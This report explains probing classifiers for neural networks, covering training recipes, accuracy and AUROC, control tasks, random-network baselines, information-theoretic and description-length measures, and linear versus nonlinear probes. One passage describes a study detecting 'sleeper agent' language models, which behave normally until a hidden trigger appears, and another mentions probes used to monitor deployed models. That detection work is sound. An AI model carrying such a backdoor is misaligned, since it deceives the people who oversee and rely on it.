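# Reading and editing concepts in neural networks with linear and nonlinear probes

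## What is a probe and how is one trained?

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of an input from the internal activity of a larger neural network. The property might be the tense of a verb, the truth of a sentence or the presence of stripes in a photograph. The larger network stays fixed while the probe is trained. If the probe predicts the property well on inputs it was not trained on, the network's internal activity carries information about the property in a form the probe can use. Researchers also use the numbers the probe has learned to look for a change inside the network that would remove the property or give it a different value.

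### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using its weights (the numbers set by training) and passes a new list to the next layer. The list that a layer computes for one input is called an activation, or hidden state. An activation can be written as a vector $h$ with $d$ entries, which is a point in a space with $d$ axes. A direction is a vector in the same space. Projecting $h$ onto a direction $v$ means taking the dot product $v \cdot h$, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

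Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute one activation per token at every layer. Most of them are transformers, a design in which each layer adds to a running total instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

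$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here the attention part moves information between tokens, the MLP part transforms each token's vector separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the running total after the attention output is added. This running total is called the residual stream, and probes on language models are usually applied to it. Since layers only add to the stream, information written by an early layer can survive to the end whether or not any later layer uses it.

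This report also refers repeatedly to the covariance of a set of activations, a $d \times d$ table that records how much each pair of entries rises and falls together across inputs. Covariance matters because a probe can cancel noise that two entries share. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first entry and nothing to the second, while unrelated noise of size 10 pushes both entries up or down together. The first entry alone is then a poor guide to the concept, but subtracting the second entry from it removes the shared noise and keeps the 1 that the concept added.

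### From a concept to a trained probe

Training a probe starts with a concept and a set of labelled inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "labelling function" for the rule that assigns each input its value of the concept, and notes that building one can take substantial human effort. The need for a labelling function also limits what probing can discover, since researchers have to think of a concept and define it clearly before they can look for it.

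*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (November 2026), a study of how language models represent people's motives, uses a typical recipe. For each motive, the positive examples are texts that state it, and the negative examples include texts about the same kind of event that state other motives. The choice of negatives matters because if they had been weather reports, a probe could have scored well just by detecting that a text was about people.

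Next, the researchers run every text through the network and save the activations at chosen layers and token positions. The motive study saved the residual stream after every third layer, starting at layer 6, at the final token of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its answer. The final token is a common choice because attention in most language models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so only the final position can draw on the whole text. Other studies pool activations from several positions. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares the last token with the average over all tokens, the maximum over tokens, and a weighted sum. An average can dilute a signal that appears at a single word, while a maximum preserves it but also preserves unrelated high values.

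Fitting the probe means adjusting its parameters until its predictions match the labels, while the network's weights stay fixed. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They blocked the training signal from flowing from the probe back into the network. Otherwise, training could add the property to the network, and the probe would no longer be measuring something that was already there.

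The probe must then be tested on held-out data, because a probe can fit almost any set of training labels by accident when each input has more numbers than there are examples. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of the reasoning that language models write out before they answer, has 2,000 examples and joins the activations at three token positions, of 3,584 entries each, into a vector of 10,752 numbers. The study therefore compresses each vector to 128 numbers first. It then uses five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts, trains a probe on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats until every part has served as the test.

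How researchers split the data also matters. The motive study keeps all texts about the same event in the same part of the split, because otherwise the probe could score well by recognising the event. If researchers try many layers or settings and keep the best, its score slightly overstates how good the probe is, because the score is partly luck. They usually avoid this by making such choices on a separate portion of the data and saving the test data for the final evaluation.

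### Three probes

Logistic regression is the standard linear probe. It computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights $w$ form a direction with one number per entry, and $b$ is a constant. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) writes out the quantity that training makes as small as possible, with $y_i = 1$ when example $i$ has the property and $y_i = 0$ when it does not:

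$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p(h_i)\big)\Big] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Confident mistakes add heavily to the sum. The last term keeps the weights small, and the researchers choose its strength $\alpha$ using a development set. This penalty is needed when some direction separates the two classes perfectly, as often happens with long activations and few examples, because training could otherwise keep lowering the sum forever by making $w$ longer. For more than two classes, the probe has one direction per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

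The mean difference needs no such optimisation. Take the average activation $\mu_+$ of the examples with the concept, subtract the average $\mu_-$ of those without it, and use the result as the direction:

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \text{read ``present'' if } v \cdot h > t$$

A natural threshold $t$ is the score of the point midway between the two averages. This probe ignores covariance, so in the noise example above it would use only the first entry and fail to cancel the noise. Logistic regression can find the better direction because, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, it is trained directly on the classification task and uses every training activation.

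A two-layer network is the simplest nonlinear probe:

$$s(h) = w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ computes many weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and $w_2$ combines the results into a score. This lets the probe respond to combinations of features, such as a property that holds when exactly one of two features is present, which no single weighted sum can capture. It also requires many more weights than a linear probe. The two-layer probe in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* takes in 128 numbers and has 256 hidden units, so its first layer has 32,768 weights, while a linear probe for a yes-or-no property would need 128.

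### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. It means little unless you know how common each label is. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) trained logistic regressions to predict facts about cities and countries. On yes-or-no facts about cities, the probes' accuracy was 0.99, but always guessing the more common answer scored 0.97. For countries, the probes scored 0.90 and guessing scored 0.86, so the probes improved more on guessing for countries even though their accuracy was lower.

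AUROC doesn't depend on how common each label is or on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

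Accuracy and AUROC can lead to different conclusions about a probe. On one task in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the linear and two-layer probes both reached about 80% accuracy, but the linear probe ranked the examples better, with an AUROC of 0.846. A probe with a perfect AUROC can still have poor accuracy if its threshold is poorly chosen.

Even a very high AUROC is limited evidence of what a direction means. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. They took the mean difference in activations between paired prompts that asked whether the model was doing something dangerous, one answered "yes" and the other "no". None of these examples contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Projection onto this direction separated triggered from ordinary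 inputs with an AUROC above 99%. But MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that the trigger shifted the activations so far that many directions would have separated the inputs.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer's activations have only two entries. Two inputs with the concept produce $(3,1)$ and $(5,1)$, and two without it produce $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The averages are $(4,1)$ and $(0,1)$, so the mean difference is $v = (4,0)$ and the midpoint is $(2,1)$. Since the second entry of $v$ is 0, the probe predicts that the concept is present when the first entry of the activation exceeds 2.

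A new input arrives with activation $(3,0)$. Its first entry is above 2, and the probe reads "present". Now make an edit, that is, change the activation while the network is running and let the computation carry on from there. Subtracting the mean difference gives

$$(3,0) - (4,0) = (-1,0)$$

and the probe reads "absent".

This change in the probe's reading follows from arithmetic alone, regardless of the network. Subtracting $v$ always lowers the first entry by 4, so any activation whose first entry was below 6 ends up below the threshold.

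How the edit affects the network's behaviour depends on the later layers. Suppose two networks have identical activations at this layer. In one, the later layers compute the output from the first entry, so the edit changes the output. In the other, they use only the second entry, which is 0 both before and after the edit, so the output stays the same. The probe is identical for both networks because it was fitted to identical data, so we can't tell the networks apart from its training or its test score.

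### Where the method came from

The earliest probes were trained on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent single words and are learned from the words that appear near them in text. In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) trained linear classifiers on embeddings from seven languages to predict part of speech, case, gender, number and tense. With one popular type of embedding, the classifier got the part of speech right 94.4% of the time. A linear classifier of this kind divides the embedding space into one convex region per class, so Köhn concluded from such high accuracy that the words of a class lie together in a single region.

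In the same year, Gupta and colleagues asked whether embeddings also contained hard facts about the world. Their results were an early warning that a probe can predict a fact from other information correlated with it. Their probe predicted countries' telephone calling codes well because the codes follow geography (those beginning with 2 are mostly African), which the embeddings reflect. It did worse than the baseline on countries' numeric ISO codes, which follow alphabetical order.

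Researchers extended the method from single words to networks that process whole sentences. *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), traces this step to Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), who classified the hidden states of a translation network to find out how much syntax it had learned without having any built in.

Alain and Bengio trained probes on successive layers of image classifiers that year. In ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories, a probe on the raw image was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% at the last point they measured. A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than the image itself. Alain and Bengio explained the improvement by arguing that layers discard some of the information and arrange the rest so that a weighted sum can extract it. A linear probe therefore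 measures how accessible a property is, and a poor score does not mean that the information is missing.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) went beyond reading a concept and measured how sensitive a network's output is to it. They trained a linear classifier on the network's activations to tell images of a concept, such as stripes, from random images. In some experiments, about 30 pictures of the concept were enough. They called the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector. They then calculated how the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activation moved a tiny distance along that vector, and counted the share of zebra pictures for which the score would rise. Because random pictures also yield a vector, they repeated the training, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts with consistent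 results.

### What researchers use probes for in 2026

Much of the work is still about what language models represent. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* looks for a distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in the activations of models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses probes to test a theory. It trains one set of probes to recover a sentence's subject, verb and object, constructs a second set directly from a mathematical account of how the parts of a sentence combine, and compares the accuracy of the two.

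Engineers use probes to monitor deployed models with little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) and *Undercurrent* (2026), a tool for running probes while a model serves its users, both have this purpose. Probes also supply directions for steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Subtracting $(4,0)$ in the worked example was steering with a multiple of $-1$.

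### Decodable, used, editable

These uses rest on different claims about a concept, and evidence for one claim does not carry over to the others.

A concept is decodable when some probe predicts it from the activations better than chance. Tests on held-out data can show this, but researchers still need a baseline, such as a control task with arbitrary labels, to measure what the probe could have learned by itself.

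A network uses a concept if its output would change when its activations encoded the concept differently. A probe is trained separately from the network, and its score doesn't measure how the activations affect the network's output. Belinkov observes that early work largely assumed that networks use the concepts probes find. Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter, then testing those hypotheses with experiments that intervene on the activations.

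A concept can be edited if someone can change its encoding to a chosen value without changing the rest of the activation's content. A changed reading on one probe is weak evidence that this is possible. The subtraction in the worked example moved the activation across a single boundary, but activations in a real network have thousands of entries. The same information may also lie along directions the probe didn't need, and later layers may be reading it from there.

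## What does a probe's high accuracy show about the network?

Suppose a linear probe gives 97% of words the right part of speech in sentences it was not trained on. This doesn't establish that the network learned about parts of speech and arranged its activations accordingly, because the probe may have learned them instead. If the activations reveal which word is present, the probe can memorise that "table" is a noun, and testing on held-out sentences won't detect this because they contain "table" too. The property may also have been easy to recover from the input, so that almost any transformation with enough outputs would keep it readable, including a network with random weights.

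### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can learn on its own by training it on labels that the network could not have learned. It uses ELMo, a 2018 language model with a layer of word embeddings followed by two layers that mix in context. The real task is to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, with common tags drawn more often, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If the draw makes "table" a verb, "table" is a verb in every sentence. Since no rule connects one word's tag to another's, a probe can do well only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. On words that were absent from the training data it can only guess. Probe selectivity is the gap between the two scores:

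$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo's first contextual layer were as follows:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 percentage points on real tags and by 21.6 points on arbitrary ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

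The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first contextual layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so the probe's slightly higher accuracy there may come from recognising words.

Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the standard baseline in 2026, but selectivity can be low for reasons other than an overly powerful probe. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks selectivity while two language models train. Selectivity was negative at every checkpoint for two properties of a sentence's grammatical tree, how far apart linked words are and how deep a word sits. A linear probe can easily read word identity from the residual stream, which makes the control labels easy to predict,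 while the real labels depend on context. Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily during training, so the negative values do not mean that the models learned nothing about them.

A control task is useful only if it tests for the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from a model's written reasoning to separate successful states from failed ones. The likely shortcut is a state's position in the reasoning, since states at some positions succeed more often than others. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A probe that only detects position would do equally well on real and shuffled labels. All 50 probes at the layers the study focuses on did better on the real labels, with an average AUROC gain of about 0.28 in a Llama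 model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

Some experiments are designed so that a probe cannot succeed by memorising labels. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the characters in a word, uses different words for training and testing. Memorised labels are useless on new words, so the paper argues that control tasks do not apply to its experiment. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning* supports this argument, because its control probes did worse than always predicting the average when the training and test sets shared no word sequences.

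### Untrained networks as a baseline

Control tasks rely on the assumption that the probe alone is responsible for learning the arbitrary labels. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and on a copy of it with randomly reset parameters. If the assumption were right, probes should learn arbitrary labels about equally well from both. Instead, a linear probe reached 48.8% accuracy on the pretrained model and 35.8% on the random one, and a nonlinear probe reached 69.6% and 45.7%. The pretrained activations were helping, presumably by making words easier to tell apart.

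The objection affects the choice of method. Li and colleagues also tried a kind of prompting in which they trained a prefix of 200 vectors, placed it before the text and let GPT-2 produce the tag itself. Prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the nonlinear probe and 40.8 for the linear one. But on the random network, prompting got only 13.1% of the real tags right, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag. The linear probe got 38.8% right and the nonlinear probe 47.9%, so by that measure prompting learned the least on its own. Li and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they suggest that noise in a random network may prevent the prefix from learning. If so, the low score is weak evidence of how much a prefix can learn when the network is trained.

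The baseline also depends on how much of the network is random. A linear probe on Hewitt and Liang's untrained network tagged 96.3% of words with the correct part of speech, almost as many as a probe on ELMo itself. They had randomised only the layers that mix in context and kept ELMo's trained word embeddings, whereas Li and colleagues randomised everything. The experiments differ in other ways, but the embeddings probably account for much of the gap between the baselines, because most words nearly always have the same part of speech.

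*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely run the same analysis on a randomised network before announcing a finding. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain responses because they had not corrected for the number of tests. Similarly, a simple probe on the activations of a fully randomised BERT, a language model from 2018, could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance. Comparing trained networks with randomised ones removed some false discoveries in probing and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

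Researchers can isolate narrower causes with other baselines, such as a network with a single block of layers reset or a checkpoint from early in training. Work on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello also uses untrained networks as baselines.

### The argument from mutual information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, went further and questioned whether probing can reveal anything about a network at all. They start from the premise that probing is an attempt to estimate mutual information. Let $T$ be the property and $R$ the activations. Then

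$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, before seeing the activations, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

A probe gives a lower bound on this quantity. Its average loss, $H_q(T \mid R)$, cannot be less than the true remaining uncertainty, so

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. Restricting the probe to raise its selectivity only worsens the estimate. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since remembering facts about individual words is part of knowing a language.

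The next premise is that processing cannot add information. A network computes its activations $R$ from the sentence $S$ alone, so $I(T;S) \ge I(T;R)$.

The last premise is that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. There are infinitely many more possible vectors than sentences, so a match is vanishingly unlikely if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the sentence from its activations. The activations therefore keep all the information in the sentence, so $I(T;R) \ge I(T;S)$.

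Together the two inequalities give

$$I(T;R) = I(T;S).$$

If a network produces different activations for every sentence, its activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence itself, whether or not the network has been trained. We would therefore learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between what a network encodes and what a probe learns. They rewrote the probe's loss as

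$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

where the last term measures how far the probe's predictions $q$ are from the true probabilities $p$. A low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that has fitted the task well. They also argued that selectivity, if computed from losses, estimates mutual information about as well as the baseline that Pimentel and colleagues had proposed. This second argument is weaker. It treats the control labels as independent of the activations, but each word determines its control label, and the activations reveal the word. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the two criteria had rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.16, although versions of the same criterion based on accuracy and on loss agreed no better.

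Pimentel and colleagues' experiments suggest that probes can also underestimate the information in a network's activations. They compared BERT with fastText, a set of word embeddings that ignore context, in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's embeddings. Yet the estimates for BERT were lower in six of the languages, and the largest gap, in Turkish, was 4.2% of the total uncertainty. The probes had finite training data and could not extract all the information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop arguing about the amount of information and define how easy it is to extract.

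### Measuring ease of extraction

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the mathematics but reject the first premise. An encrypted document and its plain text have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because the measure ignores how much computation decryption takes. The plain text is far more useful to a reader, though. Similarly, a network may make the information in a sentence easier to use, even though it cannot add any.

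To measure this work, they use a definition from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The researcher first chooses a family of functions $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes. Then

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest average loss that any function in the family can reach from the activations, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest it can reach without them. Computation can increase this kind of information. That fits Alain and Bengio's finding that image categories become easier for a linear probe to read in later layers. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the definition turns back into mutual information, and the conclusion of Pimentel and colleagues returns with it.

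Hewitt and colleagues also changed how probes are compared with a baseline. Researchers usually take the score of a probe on activations and subtract the score of a probe on word embeddings, which lowers the result if the activations have lost information that the embeddings still contain. Conditional probing instead gives the embedding to both probes and the activation to only one, so the difference shows what the activation adds. With the usual method, information about part of speech seemed to fade in the later layers of the language model RoBERTa. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the embeddings was fading, while information from context stayed readable much deeper in the network.

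Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease by counting the effort that goes into a probe's accuracy. Imagine that Alice has the activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In what Voita and Titov call the online code, they proceed as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a probe design, a training procedure and a random seed, and divide the data into blocks.
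2. Alice sends the labels of the first block without any help from a probe. With $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels that Bob has received so far.
4. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
5. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

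If the blocks end at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid h_j).$$

Suppose we send eight yes-or-no labels in blocks of two, two and four. The first block takes 2 bits. If a probe trained on those two examples still gives each label a probability of 0.5, the second block also takes 2 bits. If a probe trained on the first four examples gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the last block takes about 0.6 bits, and the total is 4.6 bits. If the probe needed more than four examples to learn anything, the total would be 8 bits. In practice, the total can be calculated from the losses of probes trained on growing portions of the data, without sending a message. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled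 the portion each time.

They tried this on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's first contextual layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for arbitrary ones, but the code was 96 kilobits long for real tags and 515 for arbitrary ones. On the word embeddings, accuracy was higher for arbitrary tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%), which makes sense because a word's real tag sometimes changes with context and its arbitrary tag never does. The code was still longer for arbitrary tags, at 302 kilobits against 173, because memorising a separate tag for each word takes a lot of data.

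Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. On another part-of-speech dataset, the probe scored 97.8% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 95.7% on a random version of that layer, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. The embeddings alone required 462 kilobits, so mixing in context with random weights achieved more than half of the trained layer's saving.

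The result can still depend on the researcher's choices. Voita and Titov tested a second code, which also counts the cost of sending the probe's weights, and it usually agreed with the online code. The exception was ELMo's second contextual layer, on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The online code was shorter for the trained network (55 kilobits, against 65 for the random one), but the other code was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits, against 56.8 for the trained one). Hewitt and colleagues add that researchers still have to choose a family of probes, which determines what counts as easy.

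### Why random features can pass a linear test

High accuracy does not settle what the network represents, even when the probe is linear and can do little by itself. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, October 2026) shows that if a network computes enough random features of an input, a linear probe can read almost any smooth property from them.

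Let $\psi_\omega(x)$ be a feature of the input $x$ computed with random weights $\omega$. Suppose the property $z(x)$ can be written as a weighted average over all the features that could have been drawn:

$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)]$$

This is the precise sense in which the property must be smooth. Now draw $d$ features at random and give feature $i$ the weight $\beta(\omega_i)/d$. The result is a linear probe, and its output is a sample average, which approaches the full average as the sample grows, just as a larger opinion poll gets closer to the population's view. If no feature exceeds $K$ in size and the average of $\beta^2$ is at most $B^2$, the expected squared error is at most

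$$\frac{K^2B^2}{d}.$$

Doubling the number of features halves this bound. The features were drawn without reference to the property, so a network could pass the test without having learned anything about the property. But the proof shows only that suitable probe weights exist. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks are wide enough for this to matter.

Kutluozen and colleagues propose running the prediction backwards as well. A normal probe predicts the properties $z$ from the activation $h$. The reverse test fits the best linear prediction of the whole activation from the properties, and calculates the share of the activation's variance that it explains:

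$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x) - Wz(x) - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x) - \mathbb{E}[h]\rVert^2}$$

A reverse fit of 1 means that the activation contains nothing except a linear copy of the properties. Suppose an activation has 100 entries with equal variance, where two hold two properties exactly and the other 98 hold unrelated numbers. A normal probe reads the properties perfectly, so its forward fit is 1, but the reverse fit is 2/100, or 0.02.

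The idea was tested in a simulation where the right answer was known. Each input began as a pair of numbers. Fixed random cosine waves turned the pair into 256 numbers, which then went through a small nonlinear network. With random weights, forward fit reached about 1 once the network was roughly 100 units wide, while reverse fit stayed near 0.2. Networks of the same design were then trained to report the original pair through a linear readout. At a width of 1,024, forward fit was 1.000 with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Reverse fit was 0.78 without the penalty and 0.99 with it.

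Their explanation is that a readout needs large weights to pick up a signal that varies only slightly, so penalising large weights during training favours putting the pair in the directions along which the activations vary most. Even a network trained to report a property need not use most of its activations to represent it, and forward fit cannot show whether it does.

The experiments on pretrained networks probed for the positions of four people and two animals in SVG-World, a set of cartoon scenes drawn for the study. They also used photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and three standard sets of simple images. The reverse fit can't exceed the share of variance in the $r$ directions with the most variance, because $r$ independent properties can linearly explain variation along at most $r$ directions. This ceiling depends on the network, so the last column below divides the reverse fit by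 it. All figures are for DINOv3-B/16, an image model trained without labels, and each cell gives the result for the pretrained network first and an untrained copy second.

| Images | Forward fit | Reverse fit | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| CelebA | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
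| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

On the cartoon scenes and photographs, pretraining clearly increased the properties' share of the activations, though only to about a third of the maximum. Five other pretrained transformers also had higher reverse fits than their untrained copies on SVG-World. The forward fit was less informative there. For ResNet-50, the image classifier that Alain and Bengio had probed, it was 0.95 before pretraining and 0.93 after. Larger DINOv3 networks had better forward fits but lower reverse fits, so positions were easier to read from their activations but accounted for less of the variance.

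Kutluozen and colleagues also drew the scenes in two styles, trained probes on one and tested them on the other. The average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the pretrained DINOv3-B/16, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for its untrained copy. The pretrained network kept its advantage when the style changed, which is hard to explain if pretraining had only supplied a richer set of arbitrary features. The image model CLIP, however, did barely better across styles than its untrained copy (0.34 against 0.31).

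The three simple image sets show that a high reverse fit is not proof of learning either. In a picture of a single object on a plain background, properties such as colour and position account for much of the variation in the pixels. The raw pixels of 3D Shapes have a reverse fit of 0.84, so a random network that barely transforms the image can also have a high reverse fit. The result also depends on how researchers encode the properties as numbers. In two of the six combinations of image set and network, changing the encoding reversed whether the pretrained or untrained version had the higher reverse fit.

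A low reverse fit shows that the chosen properties do not dominate the activations. Those properties may still be important to the network, which may represent many other things and may rely on a direction with little variance. Testing whether they are important would require editing the activations.

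## Should a probe be linear or nonlinear?

Given enough training data, a nonlinear probe should be at least as accurate as a linear one, because it can draw every boundary that a linear probe can and many more. The reason to prefer a linear probe is what its successes and failures reveal about the network. An example with two bits shows the difference.

### Exactly one of two bits

Suppose a network stores a bit $a$ in the first entry of an activation and a bit $b$ in the second. We want to know whether exactly one of them is 1, a property called exclusive-or.

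A linear probe computes $w_1a + w_2b + c$ and answers "yes" when the result is above 0. To be right in all four cases, it would need

$$c \le 0, \qquad w_1 + c > 0, \qquad w_2 + c > 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + c \le 0.$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$. Adding the other two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c \le 0$. These inequalities contradict each other, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right. For example, a probe that outputs "yes" whenever $a + b > 0.5$ fails only when both bits are 1.

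A probe with two hidden units gets all four right:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

The score is 0 when neither bit is 1, 1 when exactly one is, and $2 - 2 = 0$ when both are.

The network stored only $a$ and $b$, and the probe computed their exclusive-or. Suppose a second network computes the exclusive-or itself and writes the result to a third entry. The nonlinear probe scores perfectly on both networks, but the linear probe scores perfectly only on the second. The linear probe is therefore a better test of what a network has computed, though an imperfect one, since a wide layer of random features could also make exclusive-or linearly readable.

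### What a later layer can read

The main argument for linear probes is that they read what the next layer can read in one step. Attention heads and MLPs both begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream's entries, so a single neuron can pick up any property that lies along a direction. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda argues that directions are a natural way for networks to store features because one matrix can extract any combination of them.

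Linear scores are also easier to trace back to earlier parts of the network. Because layers only add to the residual stream, the score $w \cdot h$ splits exactly into one contribution from each earlier part. A nonlinear probe's score does not split this way.

But a network's own layers are nonlinear too. An MLP takes weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function and takes weighted sums again, just as a two-layer probe does. So even if only a two-layer probe can read a property, the network may need just one more MLP to use it.

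Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, object that researchers who use only linear probes may misjudge a network whose classes have curved boundaries. Their method examines the geometry without training a probe. It starts with each training example as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label, unless the merged region would overlap a cluster with a different label. If the method ends with one cluster per label, flat boundaries can separate the labels. On a task with 17 part-of-speech tags, it produced 17 clusters for ELMo, two sizes of BERT and the smaller RoBERTa, but 1,487 for RoBERTa-large. A linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of RoBERTa-large's training examples, so the cluster count exaggerates the problem. A few stray examples, which Zhou and Srikumar did not remove, can block many mergers.

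A linear probe can also struggle when the features lie along directions but there are too many of them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. Features are linearly represented if the activation is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. They are linearly accessible if weighted sums of the activation's entries can recover those strengths.

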